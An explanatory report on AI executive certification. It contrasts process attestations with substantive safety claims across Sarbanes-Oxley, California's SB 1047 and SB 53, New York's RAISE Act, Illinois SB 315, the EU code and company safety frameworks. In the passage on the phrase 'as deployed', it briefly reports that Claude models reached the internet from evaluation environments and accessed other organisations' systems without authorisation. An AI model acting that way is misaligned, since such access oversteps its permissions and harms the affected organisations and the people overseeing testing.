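# Process attestations and substantive safety claims in AI executive certification

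## What an executive certificate is and the two kinds of claim it can carry

An executive certificate is a written statement that a named officer of a company signs, with personal consequences for that officer if the statement is false. These consequences are in addition to the liability the company itself can face for publishing false statements. The best-known examples come from US securities law, under which a public company's chief executive and chief financial officer certify its financial reports.

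The preprint *Sarbanes-Oxley for AI* (2026) argues that AI developers report on their own capabilities, safety tests and readiness to deploy with no independent check and no personal liability for misrepresentation, and it proposes personal certification as part of the remedy. An AI executive could sign two kinds of claim. A process claim, or process attestation, is about what the company did: that it followed its safety procedures, ran its tests and disclosed the results. A substantive safety claim is about the model itself: that it is safe, or that its risk is not unreasonable. The two kinds differ in what would make them false, what a careful person could sign, and what a court could do about a lie.

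### The Sarbanes-Oxley model

The US Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in July 2002, after accounting frauds at Enron, WorldCom and other companies. The simplest function of the Act's certificates is to establish in advance, by name, who answers for a company's report. Otherwise, because knowledge in a large company is spread among many people, each of them can say that somebody else was responsible.

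Officers who sign a certificate also take on a duty to inquire. The Act does not use that phrase, but it requires them to certify that they have reviewed the report, and lawyers take the review seriously. FindLaw's *Please Sign Here*, a guide for certifying officers, advises them to read and understand the entire filing and to be able to give a basis for believing each statement in it.

Officers face criminal penalties under section 906, described below, and can also lose money. Under section 304, if a company has to restate its accounts because of misconduct, the chief executive and chief financial officer must repay the bonuses they received in the twelve months after the faulty accounts came out, along with any profits from selling the company's shares in that time. The wording does not require the misconduct to be their own.

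Section 302, whose text is in the U.S. Code (2010), directs the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, to make the two officers certify six points in every annual and quarterly report. The right-hand column below applies the distinction between process and substantive claims, which is not the Act's own vocabulary. ("Internal controls" are a company's own checks on how it records and reports information.)

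| Point | What the officers certify | Kind of claim |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | The signing officer has reviewed the report | Process |
| 2 | To the officer's knowledge, the report has no untrue statement of material fact and no misleading omission | Substantive |
| 3 | To the officer's knowledge, the financial information fairly presents the company's condition and results in all material respects | Substantive |
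| 4 | The officers are responsible for internal controls, designed them so that material information reaches them, evaluated them within the 90 days before the report, and gave their conclusions in it | Process, ending in a judgement |
| 5 | They told the auditors and the board's audit committee about significant deficiencies in the controls, and about any fraud by management or by staff with a significant role in the controls | Process |
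| 6 | They indicated in the report whether the controls changed significantly after the evaluation | Process |

A fact is material, roughly, if a false statement about it could influence the decision of whoever receives the report. The words "based on the officer's knowledge" qualify only points 2 and 3, which seems sensible because the accuracy of the accounts depends on thousands of entries that a chief executive never sees. The chief executive ought to know whether he or she evaluated the controls in the last 90 days, so that statement needs no such qualification.

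On its own, the knowledge qualifier would reward ignorance, since an officer who asked nothing could sign truthfully. Point 4 removes much of this incentive, because an officer who has to certify a system for reporting material information upwards will find it hard, though not impossible, to remain uninformed and still sign honestly. The SEC's rule under section 302 also requires companies to maintain controls over the information that their reports have to contain, and to evaluate regularly whether those controls work, according to GAO's *Certification of Disclosure in Companies' Quarterly and Annual Reports*, a review by Congress's audit office.

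Section 906 is the criminal provision. Its text, in the U.S. Code's *Failure of corporate officers to certify financial reports* (2021), requires a written statement from the same two officers with each periodic report that contains financial statements. They certify that the report "fully complies" with the reporting requirements of the Securities Exchange Act of 1934, and that the information in it fairly presents the company's condition and results in all material respects. There are two offences:

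- An officer who certifies *knowing* that the report falls short of these requirements faces a fine of up to $1 million, up to 10 years in prison, or both.
- An officer who *willfully* certifies, with the same knowledge, faces a fine of up to $5 million, up to 20 years in prison, or both.

Mens rea is the state of mind that an offence requires. Both offences require knowledge, so an officer who signs a false certificate out of carelessness commits neither. Section 906 does not define "willfully", which in US criminal law usually means something like acting while knowing that the conduct is unlawful.

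Sections 302 and 906 treat knowledge differently, which matters for anyone drafting an AI certificate. Under section 302, an officer certifies the accounts only to the officer's knowledge, so one who sincerely believes incorrect accounts has arguably signed a true statement. Under section 906, the same officer has signed a false statement but committed no crime, because the statement isn't limited to the officer's knowledge and knowledge is instead an element of the offence.

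So the standard American model of an executive certificate already mixes the two kinds of claim. The officers vouch for a result, fair presentation, and they vouch for the machinery that is supposed to produce it. It is the second that makes the first a reasonable thing to ask of them. (How often anyone has enforced these certificates is another question.)

The precedent applies only partly to AI. An auditor can check a company's financial condition against its records using the profession's agreed accounting standards, but there is no comparable record of the chance that a model will contribute to a catastrophe. Even *Sarbanes-Oxley for AI*, which supports the analogy, treats verifying AI capabilities as a distinct challenge that would require adapting the Act's provisions.

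### Frameworks, evaluations and system cards

A Sarbanes-Oxley certificate attaches to a financial report, and an AI process certificate needs a similar document to attach to. The obvious candidate is the developer's safety framework, a published document on how it tests for severe risks, sets thresholds and decides what to do when a model reaches one. METR, a research nonprofit that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea in 2023, and twelve companies had published a framework by December 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). The core of most frameworks is a capability threshold, which describes something dangerous a model might be able to do, such as giving a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. When a model reaches the threshold, the framework commits the company to stronger security or stronger safeguards. The frameworks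 vary a lot. METR found capability thresholds in nine of the twelve, conditions for halting deployment in nine and conditions for halting development in eight. All twelve have provisions for updating the framework. Publishing a framework was at first voluntary, but California's SB 53 now requires large developers to publish one and comply with it.

Frameworks depend on evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do or how it behaves. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, Anthropic ran trials to measure how much access to the model helped novices with biological-weapons work, tested how well the model could automate acquiring a pathogen, and scored it on LAB-Bench, an open-source biology benchmark. The company then compares results like these with its thresholds. A poor score is ambiguous, because the model may lack the ability or the testers may have failed to draw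 it out. METR found that seven of the twelve frameworks state an intention to test in a way that does not underestimate the model. If a framework has no such commitment, a perfunctory test might still count as the required one.

A system card, which a developer publishes with a new model, describes the evaluations the developer ran, their results and the safeguards it put in place. It is the first place to look when an officer certifies that the company disclosed its evaluations. It is also the closest thing in AI to the periodic report under Sarbanes-Oxley, though the resemblance is loose. Securities law prescribes much of the content of an annual report, and outside accountants audit the financial statements, whereas an AI developer has far more freedom over what goes into a system card. *US AI accord*, in Business Standard, notes that a developer that publishes its own safety assessments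 can become both the creator and the main assessor of its technology.

### Two specimen certificates

Two invented certificates, neither of them taken from any law, make the contrast concrete. Here is the specimen process certificate:

> In the past year the company followed its published framework in all material respects, and ran and disclosed the evaluations it requires.

And here is the specimen safety certificate:

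> Model M, as deployed, poses no unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm.

The signer of the process certificate asserts that over twelve months the company followed its framework, ran the evaluations the framework requires, and disclosed them. The phrase "in all material respects" allows for small lapses. The signer asserts nothing about how dangerous any model is. The certificate is still true if an evaluation gave an alarming result, as long as the company published the result and took whatever steps the framework prescribes.

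A certificate that a company followed its safety framework can be true even if the framework is weak or narrow. In METR's comparison, Meta's framework covered cybersecurity and chemical and biological risks, while xAI's covered malicious use and loss of control, meaning a model that escapes human direction. Officers of the two companies could have signed identically worded certificates that covered different risks. A reader would have learned nothing from the Meta officer's certificate about how the company handles loss of control.

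The two kinds of claim can overlap. Under OpenAI's framework, as METR quotes it, the company holds back a model that reaches its "High" capability threshold until the associated risks are "sufficiently minimized". An OpenAI officer who certified compliance with that rule would also be indirectly certifying a judgement about risk.

The signer of the safety certificate makes a claim about the model itself without explaining the basis for it. The certificate contains no test, framework or document that a reader could check. A legislature can quantify "catastrophic". SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from one incident of a listed kind. "Unreasonable" is harder to quantify, because one signer may tolerate a one-in-a-thousand yearly chance of such an incident while another finds it appalling,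 and both could sign the same statement.

The phrase "as deployed" covers the safeguards around the released model but excludes training and testing, where several recent accidents took place. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* mentions four cases that Anthropic has reported, in which Claude models reached the internet from evaluation environments and accessed other organisations' systems without authorisation. Meta and OpenAI have also disclosed testing incidents. Even a far worse accident during testing would fall outside the safety certificate, though it might well show a breach of the company's framework and so bear on the process certificate.

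### Past facts, opinions and promises

The process certificate is about the past. By the day of signing, the company either ran an evaluation or did not, and later events cannot change that. The safety certificate is worded as a present fact, but it is an opinion about how likely a disaster is and how much risk is acceptable. If Model M later contributed to a disaster, that would not by itself prove the opinion wrong, since unlikely things do happen, nor would ten years without a disaster prove it right.

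Unlike a claim about the past or present, a promise about the future is neither true nor false when someone makes it; the maker later keeps it or breaks it. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a prominent set of such promises, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI). The accord describes four layers of control: internal controls on models during training and deployment, an internal team to check that the controls work, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee to receive the reports. These commitments are mostly about process, but one concerns an outcome. In the text reproduced in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), the internal controls are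 to ensure that models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".

The accord resembles a certificate in that six executives signed it, but they were committing their companies to future conduct, so they had no past fact to inquire into. They also took on no legal exposure. Trump called the accord "morally binding". It has no penalties and no enforcement mechanism, as NDTV Profit's *Trump, Tech Leaders Sign AI Agreement, List Four Steps On Frontier Responsibilities* (2026) points out, and it leaves open who will choose the auditors and what standards they will apply. According to AP's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*, the companies were already taking some of the promised measures in some form or had committed to them before. If a measure was already in place, an officer could have certified that fact instead of making a promise.

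A deadline makes it easier to judge whether a promise has been kept. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists the milestones set when administration officials met the signatory companies on 3 December 2026. The companies agreed to form an internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December, and they "will aim" to have an independent board committee review compliance by 31 January 2027. Once the first deadline has passed, the statement "we hired an external auditor by 31 December" is either true or false for each of the six companies. The board review is a weaker commitment, since a company that aimed to meet the deadline and missed it has arguably kept its word.

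### Three tests for a signed statement

The value of a certificate depends on its falsifiability, honesty and prosecutability as well as its truth. The signed statement is falsifiable if evidence could show it to be untrue and that evidence can be obtained in practice, which rules out a test log the company has deleted. The signer is honest if he or she believes the statement, has grounds for it and does not mislead by it, since even a literally accurate sentence can mislead. The certificate is prosecutable if a prosecutor could prove each element of an offence of false certification against the signer beyond reasonable doubt.

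A statement can pass one of these tests and fail another. Suppose a framework requires five evaluations, and the head of safety tells the chief executive in writing that the company ran and disclosed all five. She questions him, looks at his summary, and signs the process certificate. In fact the company ran only four, and the missing one was important. The computing logs have no record of it, so her statement is falsifiable, and it is false. She was honest, because she believed the statement and had decent grounds for it. Under an offence built like section 906, a prosecutor would have no case against her, because she did not know the statement was false.

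## What AI laws and bills have asked developers to sign

The most demanding certificates in any US bill on frontier AI (the most capable models) were probably those in early drafts of California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024. Its successor, SB 53, became law a year later and has no officer's certificate. New York and Illinois have followed SB 53 closely, and their laws probably have none either. To compare these texts, it helps to ask who signs, what the signer asserts, what the penalty is for a false statement, and whether the assertion is about process or safety.

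### The two certificates in SB 1047

State senator Scott Wiener introduced the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) in February 2024, and legislators amended it ten times before passing it at the end of August. It applied only to models that took enormous computing power to train. The early drafts centred on "hazardous capabilities", such as the ability to help someone create a weapon that causes mass casualties, or to cause at least $500 million of damage through cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. A capability counted only if the harm would be significantly harder to cause without the model.

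The California Legislature's draft of 8 April required a developer to decide, before training a model, whether it could make a "positive safety determination". A developer could make one if it could reasonably rule out that the model had a hazardous capability or might come close to having one, after allowing for a safety margin and for possible changes to the model after training. A developer that made one had to send the state a certification, under penalty of perjury, stating the basis for the determination.

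A developer that could not reach it instead had many duties, including securing the model against theft, being able to shut it down completely, and writing and following a "safety and security protocol", which is much the same as a safety framework. The developer's chief technology officer, or someone more senior, had to sign an annual certificate of compliance.

A developer cannot test a model before it exists, so the April draft let it compare the planned model with a reference model. The developer could make the determination if the planned model would score lower on all the relevant benchmarks and have no greater general capability. The reference could be a model that manifestly lacked hazardous capabilities or one that already had a determination. This gave the developer something fairly concrete to certify, but it was little help to a frontier company, whose next model is meant to outperform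 all earlier ones. Such a company would have had to wait until after training to try again, using capability tests.

| Version | Certificate | Who signs | What the signer asserts | Penalty for the signer | Kind of claim |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| April 2024 | Positive safety determination | The developer (no officer named) | It can reasonably exclude a hazardous capability, for stated reasons | Perjury | Safety |
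| April 2024 | Annual certificate | Chief technology officer or more senior | Compliance with the bill's duties | None in the clause itself | Mixed |
| June 2024 | Limited duty exemption | The developer (no officer named) | There is reasonable assurance that the model has no hazardous capability, for stated reasons | Perjury | Safety |
| June 2024 | Annual certificate | Chief technology officer or more senior | Compliance with the bill's duties | Perjury | Mixed |
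| As passed, August 2024 | Annual statement of compliance | Chief technology officer or more senior | Compliance, with an assessment of the remaining risk | None in the bill | Mixed |

The annual certificate was mostly a process claim, but the officer had to certify compliance with a whole section of the bill, including a duty to hold back any model that still posed an unreasonable risk of causing one of the listed harms. An officer who signed was therefore also vouching, indirectly, for the safety of the models the company had released. The version that passed has the same feature. Drafters who define "compliance" by reference to a statute need to check whether it contains a safety standard, because the signer will be certifying that standard too.

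The April draft put the perjury penalty and the named officer in separate clauses. The safety certification carried the perjury penalty, but its clause placed the duty to certify on the developer, which is normally a company, and did not identify a person who had to sign. The annual certificate's clause identified an officer but did not mention perjury. This may have been an oversight, since the official summary at the top of the bill mentions an expansion of the crime of perjury directly after describing the annual certificate, and by June that certificate's clause included the words "under penalty of perjury".

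The design also gave developers a reason to be optimistic. A developer willing to certify that its model was harmless avoided most of the bill's duties, while one with more doubts had to meet them all and have an officer sign every year. The draft partly offset this by giving no protection to an unreasonable determination, meaning one that was inaccurate because the developer had failed to take account of a foreseeable risk. A risk was foreseeable if another developer of a comparable model, or certain official and standards bodies, had already identified it. But the draft excused a good-faith error if the developer reported it within 30 days of finishing training and stopped operating the model until it had met the other duties.

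### The end of the safety certificate

By 5 June, the California Legislature's draft had renamed the determination the "limited duty exemption" and made it optional. The developer now had to provide "reasonable assurance" that the model did not have a hazardous capability and would not come close to having one, rather than reasonably exclude the possibility. Under a new definition, reasonable assurance "does not mean full certainty or practical certainty". This matters to a person deciding whether to sign, because it is hard to exclude a possibility while admitting some doubt about it.

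The same draft applied the penalty of perjury more widely, covering the exemption claimed before training, a filing after training in which the developer had to set out its testing methods and results, and the annual certificate.

The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), an analysis for a hearing on 18 June, lists eliminating the exemption among the committee's proposed amendments, and legislators amended the bill two days later. The amended bill kept the annual certificate but gave every developer of a covered model the same duties, and developers could no longer exempt themselves by signing a statement.

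That removed the only free-standing safety claim from the bill. The safety standard remained as a prohibition on putting a model to commercial or public use if there was an unreasonable risk that it would cause or enable a critical harm. A critical harm was roughly the kind of disaster that the earlier definition of hazardous capabilities had covered. The prohibition itself did not require anyone to state that the risk was reasonable, but the annual certificate did, because it covered compliance with the prohibition along with everything else.

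### The argument over perjury

The perjury penalty became one of the most contested parts of the bill. *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024), a commentary from the think tank Brookings, recounts the main attacks. Y Combinator, a startup accelerator, promoted the idea that developers could go to jail simply for failing to anticipate how someone would misuse their software. Other critics complained that developers would have to prove or guarantee that no use of a model could cause a catastrophe, which a group of Caltech researchers called "virtually impossible".

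This reading of the bill was wrong, or at least badly exaggerated. The draft the Caltech researchers criticised required reasonable assurance and expressly stated that this did not mean certainty. Perjury in California requires willfully stating as true something one knows to be false. Wiener made the same point in his reply to Y Combinator and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, writing that "Good faith mistakes are not perjury" and that incorrect predictions about a model's performance were not perjury either.

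The critics had a point, because a developer that certified reasonable assurance was judging what a model might do in other people's hands, and that judgement would look terrible if a disaster followed. Brookings reports a worry that an ambitious prosecutor could use the perjury clause adversarially. This complaint is much harder to make about a process claim, since an officer can know whether the company ran a test in March without predicting anything. But the annual certificate covered the duty to avoid unreasonable risk as well as the procedural duties, so its defenders could not easily reply that the officer was only swearing to facts.

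The Los Angeles Times (2024) reported that Wiener's August amendments removed the penalty for perjury and changed the legal standard for the safety of models. Calvin described the changes in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, written for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors. The bill would create no new criminal liability. Developers would submit "statements" of compliance instead of "certifications", and would send them to the state's Attorney General instead of a new regulator, which the amendments eliminated. "Reasonable assurance" became "reasonable care", the care a reasonable person would have taken in the same situation.

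Brookings thought the loss of the perjury penalty might not make much difference, because prosecutors rarely charge perjury and even more rarely secure a conviction. This seems right about convictions, but it may underrate the effect on signers, who have good reason to read a document carefully when it mentions perjury above the signature. Brookings itself notes that the penalty serves mostly to emphasise the need for truthful statements.

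### What the final statement had to contain

The bill that the California Legislature passed still required a signature. Each year the developer had to send the Attorney General a statement of compliance signed by the chief technology officer or a more senior corporate officer, with the first one due within 30 days of a model's first commercial or public use. The statement had to include at least:

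- an assessment of the nature and size of the critical harms that the model might reasonably cause or enable, with the result of the developer's pre-release assessment
- an assessment of the risk that following the safety protocol would *not* be enough to prevent those harms
- a description of how the signing officer had verified compliance, including the materials the officer reviewed, the testing that supported the statement, and contact details for any third parties the developer had relied on

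In most certificates, the signer states that all is well, but the assessment of residual risk required the company to estimate how likely its own precautions were to fail. Unlike the specimen safety certificate, it could be truthful and complete even if the answer was "quite likely". However, that answer would have given the Attorney General evidence that the company was breaking the prohibition on unreasonable risk. This creates a strong incentive to write a reassuring estimate, which is difficult to challenge when the risk is hard to measure.

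The description of how the officer verified compliance seems the more useful of the two. Under Sarbanes-Oxley, an officer certifies having reviewed the report, but SB 1047 would have required the officer to describe the review. The chief executive who honestly signed a false certificate on her head of safety's word would have had to state that she had questioned him and read his summary but had not looked at the logs. Lying about this would have been easier to prosecute than a mistaken belief. The Attorney General could then have judged how far to rely on her certificate before anything went wrong.

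Two other provisions supported the statement. The safety protocol had to state its requirements objectively and in enough detail for an outsider to tell whether the developer had followed them. From January 2026, the developer also had to hire an independent auditor every year to check its compliance, and the lead auditor had to sign the report. The developer had to publish a redacted audit report but did not have to publish the officer's statement.

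The bill did little to penalise the officer who signed. The developer had the duty to submit the statement and faced the main civil penalty, which was capped at 10 per cent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model for a first violation and 30 per cent for later ones. For a model trained with $100 million of computing power, the caps would be $10 million and $30 million. This penalty applied only if the violation caused death, bodily harm, property damage or theft, or created an imminent threat to public safety, a restriction Brookings attributes to a request from Anthropic. If an officer had signed a false statement and no such harm or threat had resulted, the Attorney General could have asked a court for an injunction or a declaration but not for this penalty.

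Calvin argued that existing California law on false documents submitted to a public agency would still cover the statements, so the officer might still face personal consequences. The final bill kept the signature and left those consequences to other laws.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. In his veto message, he objected mainly that the bill selected models by size and cost, regardless of how people would use them. The veto is therefore weak evidence of what he thought about officers' signatures.

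### SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315

Exactly a year later, Newsom signed a narrower bill by the same senator, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), which became the first US law on frontier AI. New York followed with its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, and Illinois with SB 315, which its governor signed on 6 July 2026. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares the three and describes them as laws about transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

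| Law | Status in December 2026 | What the largest developers must do | Officer's certificate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California SB 53 | In force | Publish a safety framework and comply with it, publish a report with each new model, report serious incidents | None |
| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Much the same, with a more detailed framework and faster incident reports | Probably none |
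| Illinois SB 315 | Takes effect on 1 January 2027, with the framework and audit duties starting a year later | Much the same, plus an annual independent audit | Probably none |

SB 53's main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must write, implement, comply with and publish a framework covering ten topics, including capability thresholds, safeguards, the use of outside assessors and internal governance. With each new model, they must publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and the other steps taken to fulfil the framework. They can put these summaries in a system card. If a developer breaks its own framework, the Attorney General can sue for up to $1 million per violation.

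Together, these duties cover nearly everything in the specimen process certificate, but nobody has to sign anything. SB 53 penalises materially false statements about compliance, except reasonable statements made in good faith, but the penalty falls on the company. Under this Act, an executive who never asks whether the company is following its framework risks the company's money but not their own.

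A company could fill the gap itself by describing an annual sign-off by a named executive in its framework, since one of the ten topics is the governance practices that ensure the company carries out the framework. If it later skipped the sign-off, it would breach its framework and therefore the Act. However, nothing in SB 53 requires or encourages companies to do this, and a lawyer might well advise against it.

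SB 53 has no equivalent of SB 1047's prohibition. A developer that assessed its model, found a catastrophic risk, published the finding and released the model anyway would not violate SB 53 unless its own framework ruled out the release. The legislature mentioned "due care" only in the Act's opening findings, where it says that collective safety will depend partly on it. SB 53 does not require any executive to claim that a model is safe, but it does invite substantive claims from employees. It protects staff responsible for managing catastrophic risks if they report that the company's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from such a risk and have reasonable cause to believe it.

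New York's law started out more ambitious. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred model releases that posed certain risks (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). The test was whether releasing the model would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. This prohibition was close to the specimen safety certificate, because a developer would have had to reach the same judgement to comply. After negotiations with the governor, New York replaced this version with one that was modelled on California's law and appears to omit the prohibition. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes the resulting RAISE Act as harmonising directly with existing rules, with a core of published frameworks and incident reports.

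There is fairly good, though indirect, evidence that RAISE does not require a personal certificate from executives. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for staff at AI companies, names two differences from SB 53. Developers have 72 hours to report an incident instead of 15 days, and their frameworks have to be more detailed. The guide calls the law "otherwise quite similar". A guide for these readers would probably have listed such a certificate as a difference, but it might have left out a signature on some routine filing.

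Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) reports that Illinois's SB 315 closely mirrors SB 53 and the overhauled RAISE Act. SB 315 goes further by requiring large developers to submit to third-party audits, which Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) identifies as the first such requirement in any state. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) explains that the auditors check whether companies are complying with their own standards. A finding of full compliance would therefore support a process claim, but it would not establish that the standards were good.

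The law firm Akerman loosely compares SB 315 to the federal securities laws, because Illinois requires disclosure and lets the public judge the models. The comparison is fair, but the state AI laws are more like securities regulation before Sarbanes-Oxley than securities regulation today.

### Perjury for a privacy assessment

California still requires executives to certify information under penalty of perjury in a related field, privacy regulation. The California Privacy Protection Agency's rules require businesses to carry out risk assessments before they process personal data in certain ways, such as using automated systems to make significant decisions about people. The business must report on these assessments to the agency. A member of its executive management must attest that the business conducted the required assessments during the period covered, and declare under penalty of perjury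 that the submitted information is true and correct. The first reports are due in April 2028.

This is almost entirely a process claim. The executive swears only that the assessment took place and that the report about it is accurate. The executive doesn't swear that the automated system is fair or that its benefits outweigh its risks to privacy, although the assessment must address questions of that kind.

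These rules concern privacy and often apply to firms that are not AI developers, so we can learn little from them about catastrophic risk. But they show that, within about a year of the dispute over SB 1047, California regulators were willing to attach a criminal penalty to an executive's statement about a risk assessment, as long as the executive was vouching for the work and not the result.

### Federal proposals and the European code

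In 2025, Anthropic proposed a transparency law for frontier AI that would require large developers to publish their safety frameworks and certify that they were complying with them. Lying about compliance would be unlawful. SB 53, which became law a few months later, bans false statements but doesn't require certification. The omission matters because the ban only affects companies that make statements. SB 53 requires some disclosure with each new model, but a developer never has to state outright that it has complied with its framework over the past year.

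Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act, which precedes formal introduction in Congress, on 4 June 2026. Mondaq's *Congress And State Lawmakers Are Racing To Keep Up With AI* (2026) describes it as a national version of the states' approach to frontier models that would also override certain state laws on AI development for three years. SB 53 has a clause that makes it yield if Congress passes a law overriding the states.

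Senators have also held talks on a duty of care for AI developers. Certifying that a developer has met such a duty is hard to classify as either a process claim or a safety claim. Under the final version of SB 1047, a court deciding whether a developer had taken reasonable care would have considered the quality of its safety protocol, how closely the developer had followed it, how it compared with the protocols of similar developers, and how rigorously the developer had investigated the risks. None of these factors would have been conclusive. An officer certifying that "the company took reasonable care" would be describing the company's conduct, as in a process claim, and judging whether it was good enough, as in a safety claim. The officer could use a checklist for only one of the four factors, whether the company followed its protocol.

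The proposed FRONTIER Act would bring in outside judgement, with federally licensed bodies assessing whether a developer's risk mitigation is adequate.

Europe has gone furthest in asking developers for a conclusion about risk. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI sets out how developers can comply with the EU AI Act, and its signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, according to Kodama and Chen. Enforcement was due to begin in August 2026. A signatory must decide whether the systemic risks of its most advanced models (large-scale dangers such as help with biological weapons or loss of control) are acceptable, and it commits to going ahead only if they are. It must also justify the decision in a report to the EU's AI Office, so it makes a substantive claim about the model in writing to a regulator.

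A company can make this claim more easily than it could swear to a certificate of safety, for two reasons. First, the company sets its own criteria for what is acceptable, within the code's limits, so it is partly claiming to have met a standard it chose. Second, the decision is the company's, and the code does not require an executive to swear to it personally. Companies sign the code as a commitment about future conduct, as they did with the White House accord, but this commitment is backed by a regulator. Companies that decline to sign, as Meta did, have to show the Commission by other means that they comply with the Act.

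The code also keeps an idea from SB 1047's earliest draft. Signatories must normally bring in independent external evaluators for a new model, but Kodama and Chen note an exception where the new model is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one. As with the draft's positive safety determination, a favourable comparison with an existing model reduces the developer's duties. The code's exception removes only one requirement, however, while the determination would have exempted the developer from most of the bill's requirements.

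### Which claims legislators kept

U.S. legislators have kept the process duties but dropped the safety claims and the signatures. California's legislators dropped the certificate of safety in June 2024 and the perjury penalty in August, and SB 53 has neither the prohibition on unreasonable risk nor the officer's statement. New York passed a similar prohibition and then replaced the bill that contained it. All of these laws require developers to publish a framework and follow it. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus on this requirement, and GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (2026) suggests that the three states coordinated their laws.

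Some provisions were probably removed from these bills because companies disliked them and had the influence to get them taken out, so the pattern may not wholly reflect considered judgement. According to NYU Stern, New York also passed an audit requirement, then quietly removed it after months of negotiation in which industry had heavy influence. A preference for process over safety claims cannot explain that removal, because an audit of compliance is itself a process measure.

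The loss of the signature is also hard to explain on principle. The best objection to SB 1047's certificates was that nobody can honestly swear to what a model will do when strangers use it. That justifies dropping the safety claim, and perhaps separating it from the compliance statement, but not excusing an officer from confirming that the company did what it had publicly said it would do. The specimen process certificate would require one person at a company already subject to SB 53 to find out whether the company had met its existing safety duties and to sign the answer, without adding any new safety duty.

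## How a claim to have followed a safety framework can be shown false

The specimen process certificate is a single sentence, but anyone who wants to refute it has to identify the separate assertions in it. "Its published framework" means whichever version was in force at the time, and "the evaluations it requires" means specific tests on specific models, some with deadlines. The sentence contains or implies six assertions, and a different record could refute each one.

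| Assertion | Record that could refute it | Who has the record |
| --- | --- | --- |
| This version of the framework applied | Dated copies of the framework, and the company's changelog | Anyone who archived the page |
| It applied to this model from this date | The release announcement, or access logs for use inside the company | The public for a release, the company for internal use |
| These evaluations were due | The framework's text, and the company's decision on whether it covered the model | The public for the text, the company for the decision |
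| The company ran them | Computing logs, saved outputs, invoices from outside testers | The company and its testers |
| It disclosed the results in time | The date of the system card, and the internal results to compare with it | The public for the date, the company for the results |
| The right person approved the decision | Minutes, or a signed decision | The company |

Outsiders can prove only some breaches of a safety framework on their own. They can show that a system card came out late, but they would usually need a whistleblower, an auditor or a court order to show that a test never ran.

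Internal records are more useful when a framework requires written reports, because a missing report is then itself a breach. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires automated evaluations of every covered model before deployment. Staff compile the results into a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee. If the model has reached a High capability threshold, the group also reviews a Safeguards Report before making its recommendation. A Capabilities Report dated after the model's release would be strong evidence against the certificate.

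Missing minutes from the Safety Advisory Group would be weaker evidence of a breach. The framework allows company leaders to decide without the group, and the chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision. If an investigator found that the group had never met about a model, that would be worrying but not necessarily a breach.

The framework also leaves the choice of tests to the company. OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, in February 2026. The company's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) discloses that it ran only 34 of the 40 challenges in CVE-Bench, a test of attacks on web applications, because of technical problems. An officer could still have certified that the company ran the required evaluations, because the framework does not mention CVE-Bench.

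Establishing which version applied is easier. ConductAtlas (2026) keeps dated copies of the web page for one of OpenAI's frameworks, each with a hash, a string computed from the text that changes if the text does. An outsider can use these to show what the page contained on a given day. Someone still has to read each update to see whether it matters, because the one ConductAtlas detected on 11 August 2026 changed only one sentence, about a featured article.

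### Dates, judgements and permissions

How easily anyone can refute the certificate depends mostly on how the developer worded its framework. Four of the clauses in the table come from a May 2026 version of OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company names as its framework under SB 53. The fifth comes from version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, as Semafor described it in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

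| Developer | Clause, in summary | What could refute a claim to have followed it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | Publish material changes to the framework, with reasons, within 30 days | Two dates |
| OpenAI | Assess the framework at least once every 12 months | The lack of a dated assessment |
| OpenAI | Do not deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds "acceptable risk levels" | A judgement about risk, or the company's own documents |
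| OpenAI | The company "may solicit and obtain input from external experts" | Nothing |
| Anthropic | No pause for lack of safeguards if the company has no significant lead over a competitor | A judgement about the lead |

The first two clauses are easy to check but require little. OpenAI could satisfy the second with a superficial assessment, and under the first it can argue that a change was not material.

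OpenAI gives no figure for the acceptable level of risk in the third clause, so an outsider who thinks a released model is too dangerous can only set their opinion against the company's. But a claim to have followed a clause that depends on judgement can sometimes be refuted. If the Safety Advisory Group wrote that a model's risk was unacceptable and the company released it unchanged, that memo would be strong evidence against the claim. OpenAI also commits to documenting why it considers a model's risks acceptable, and the foreseeable conditions under which that justification might fail. An investigator could check whether the document exists and whether any of those conditions has since occurred.

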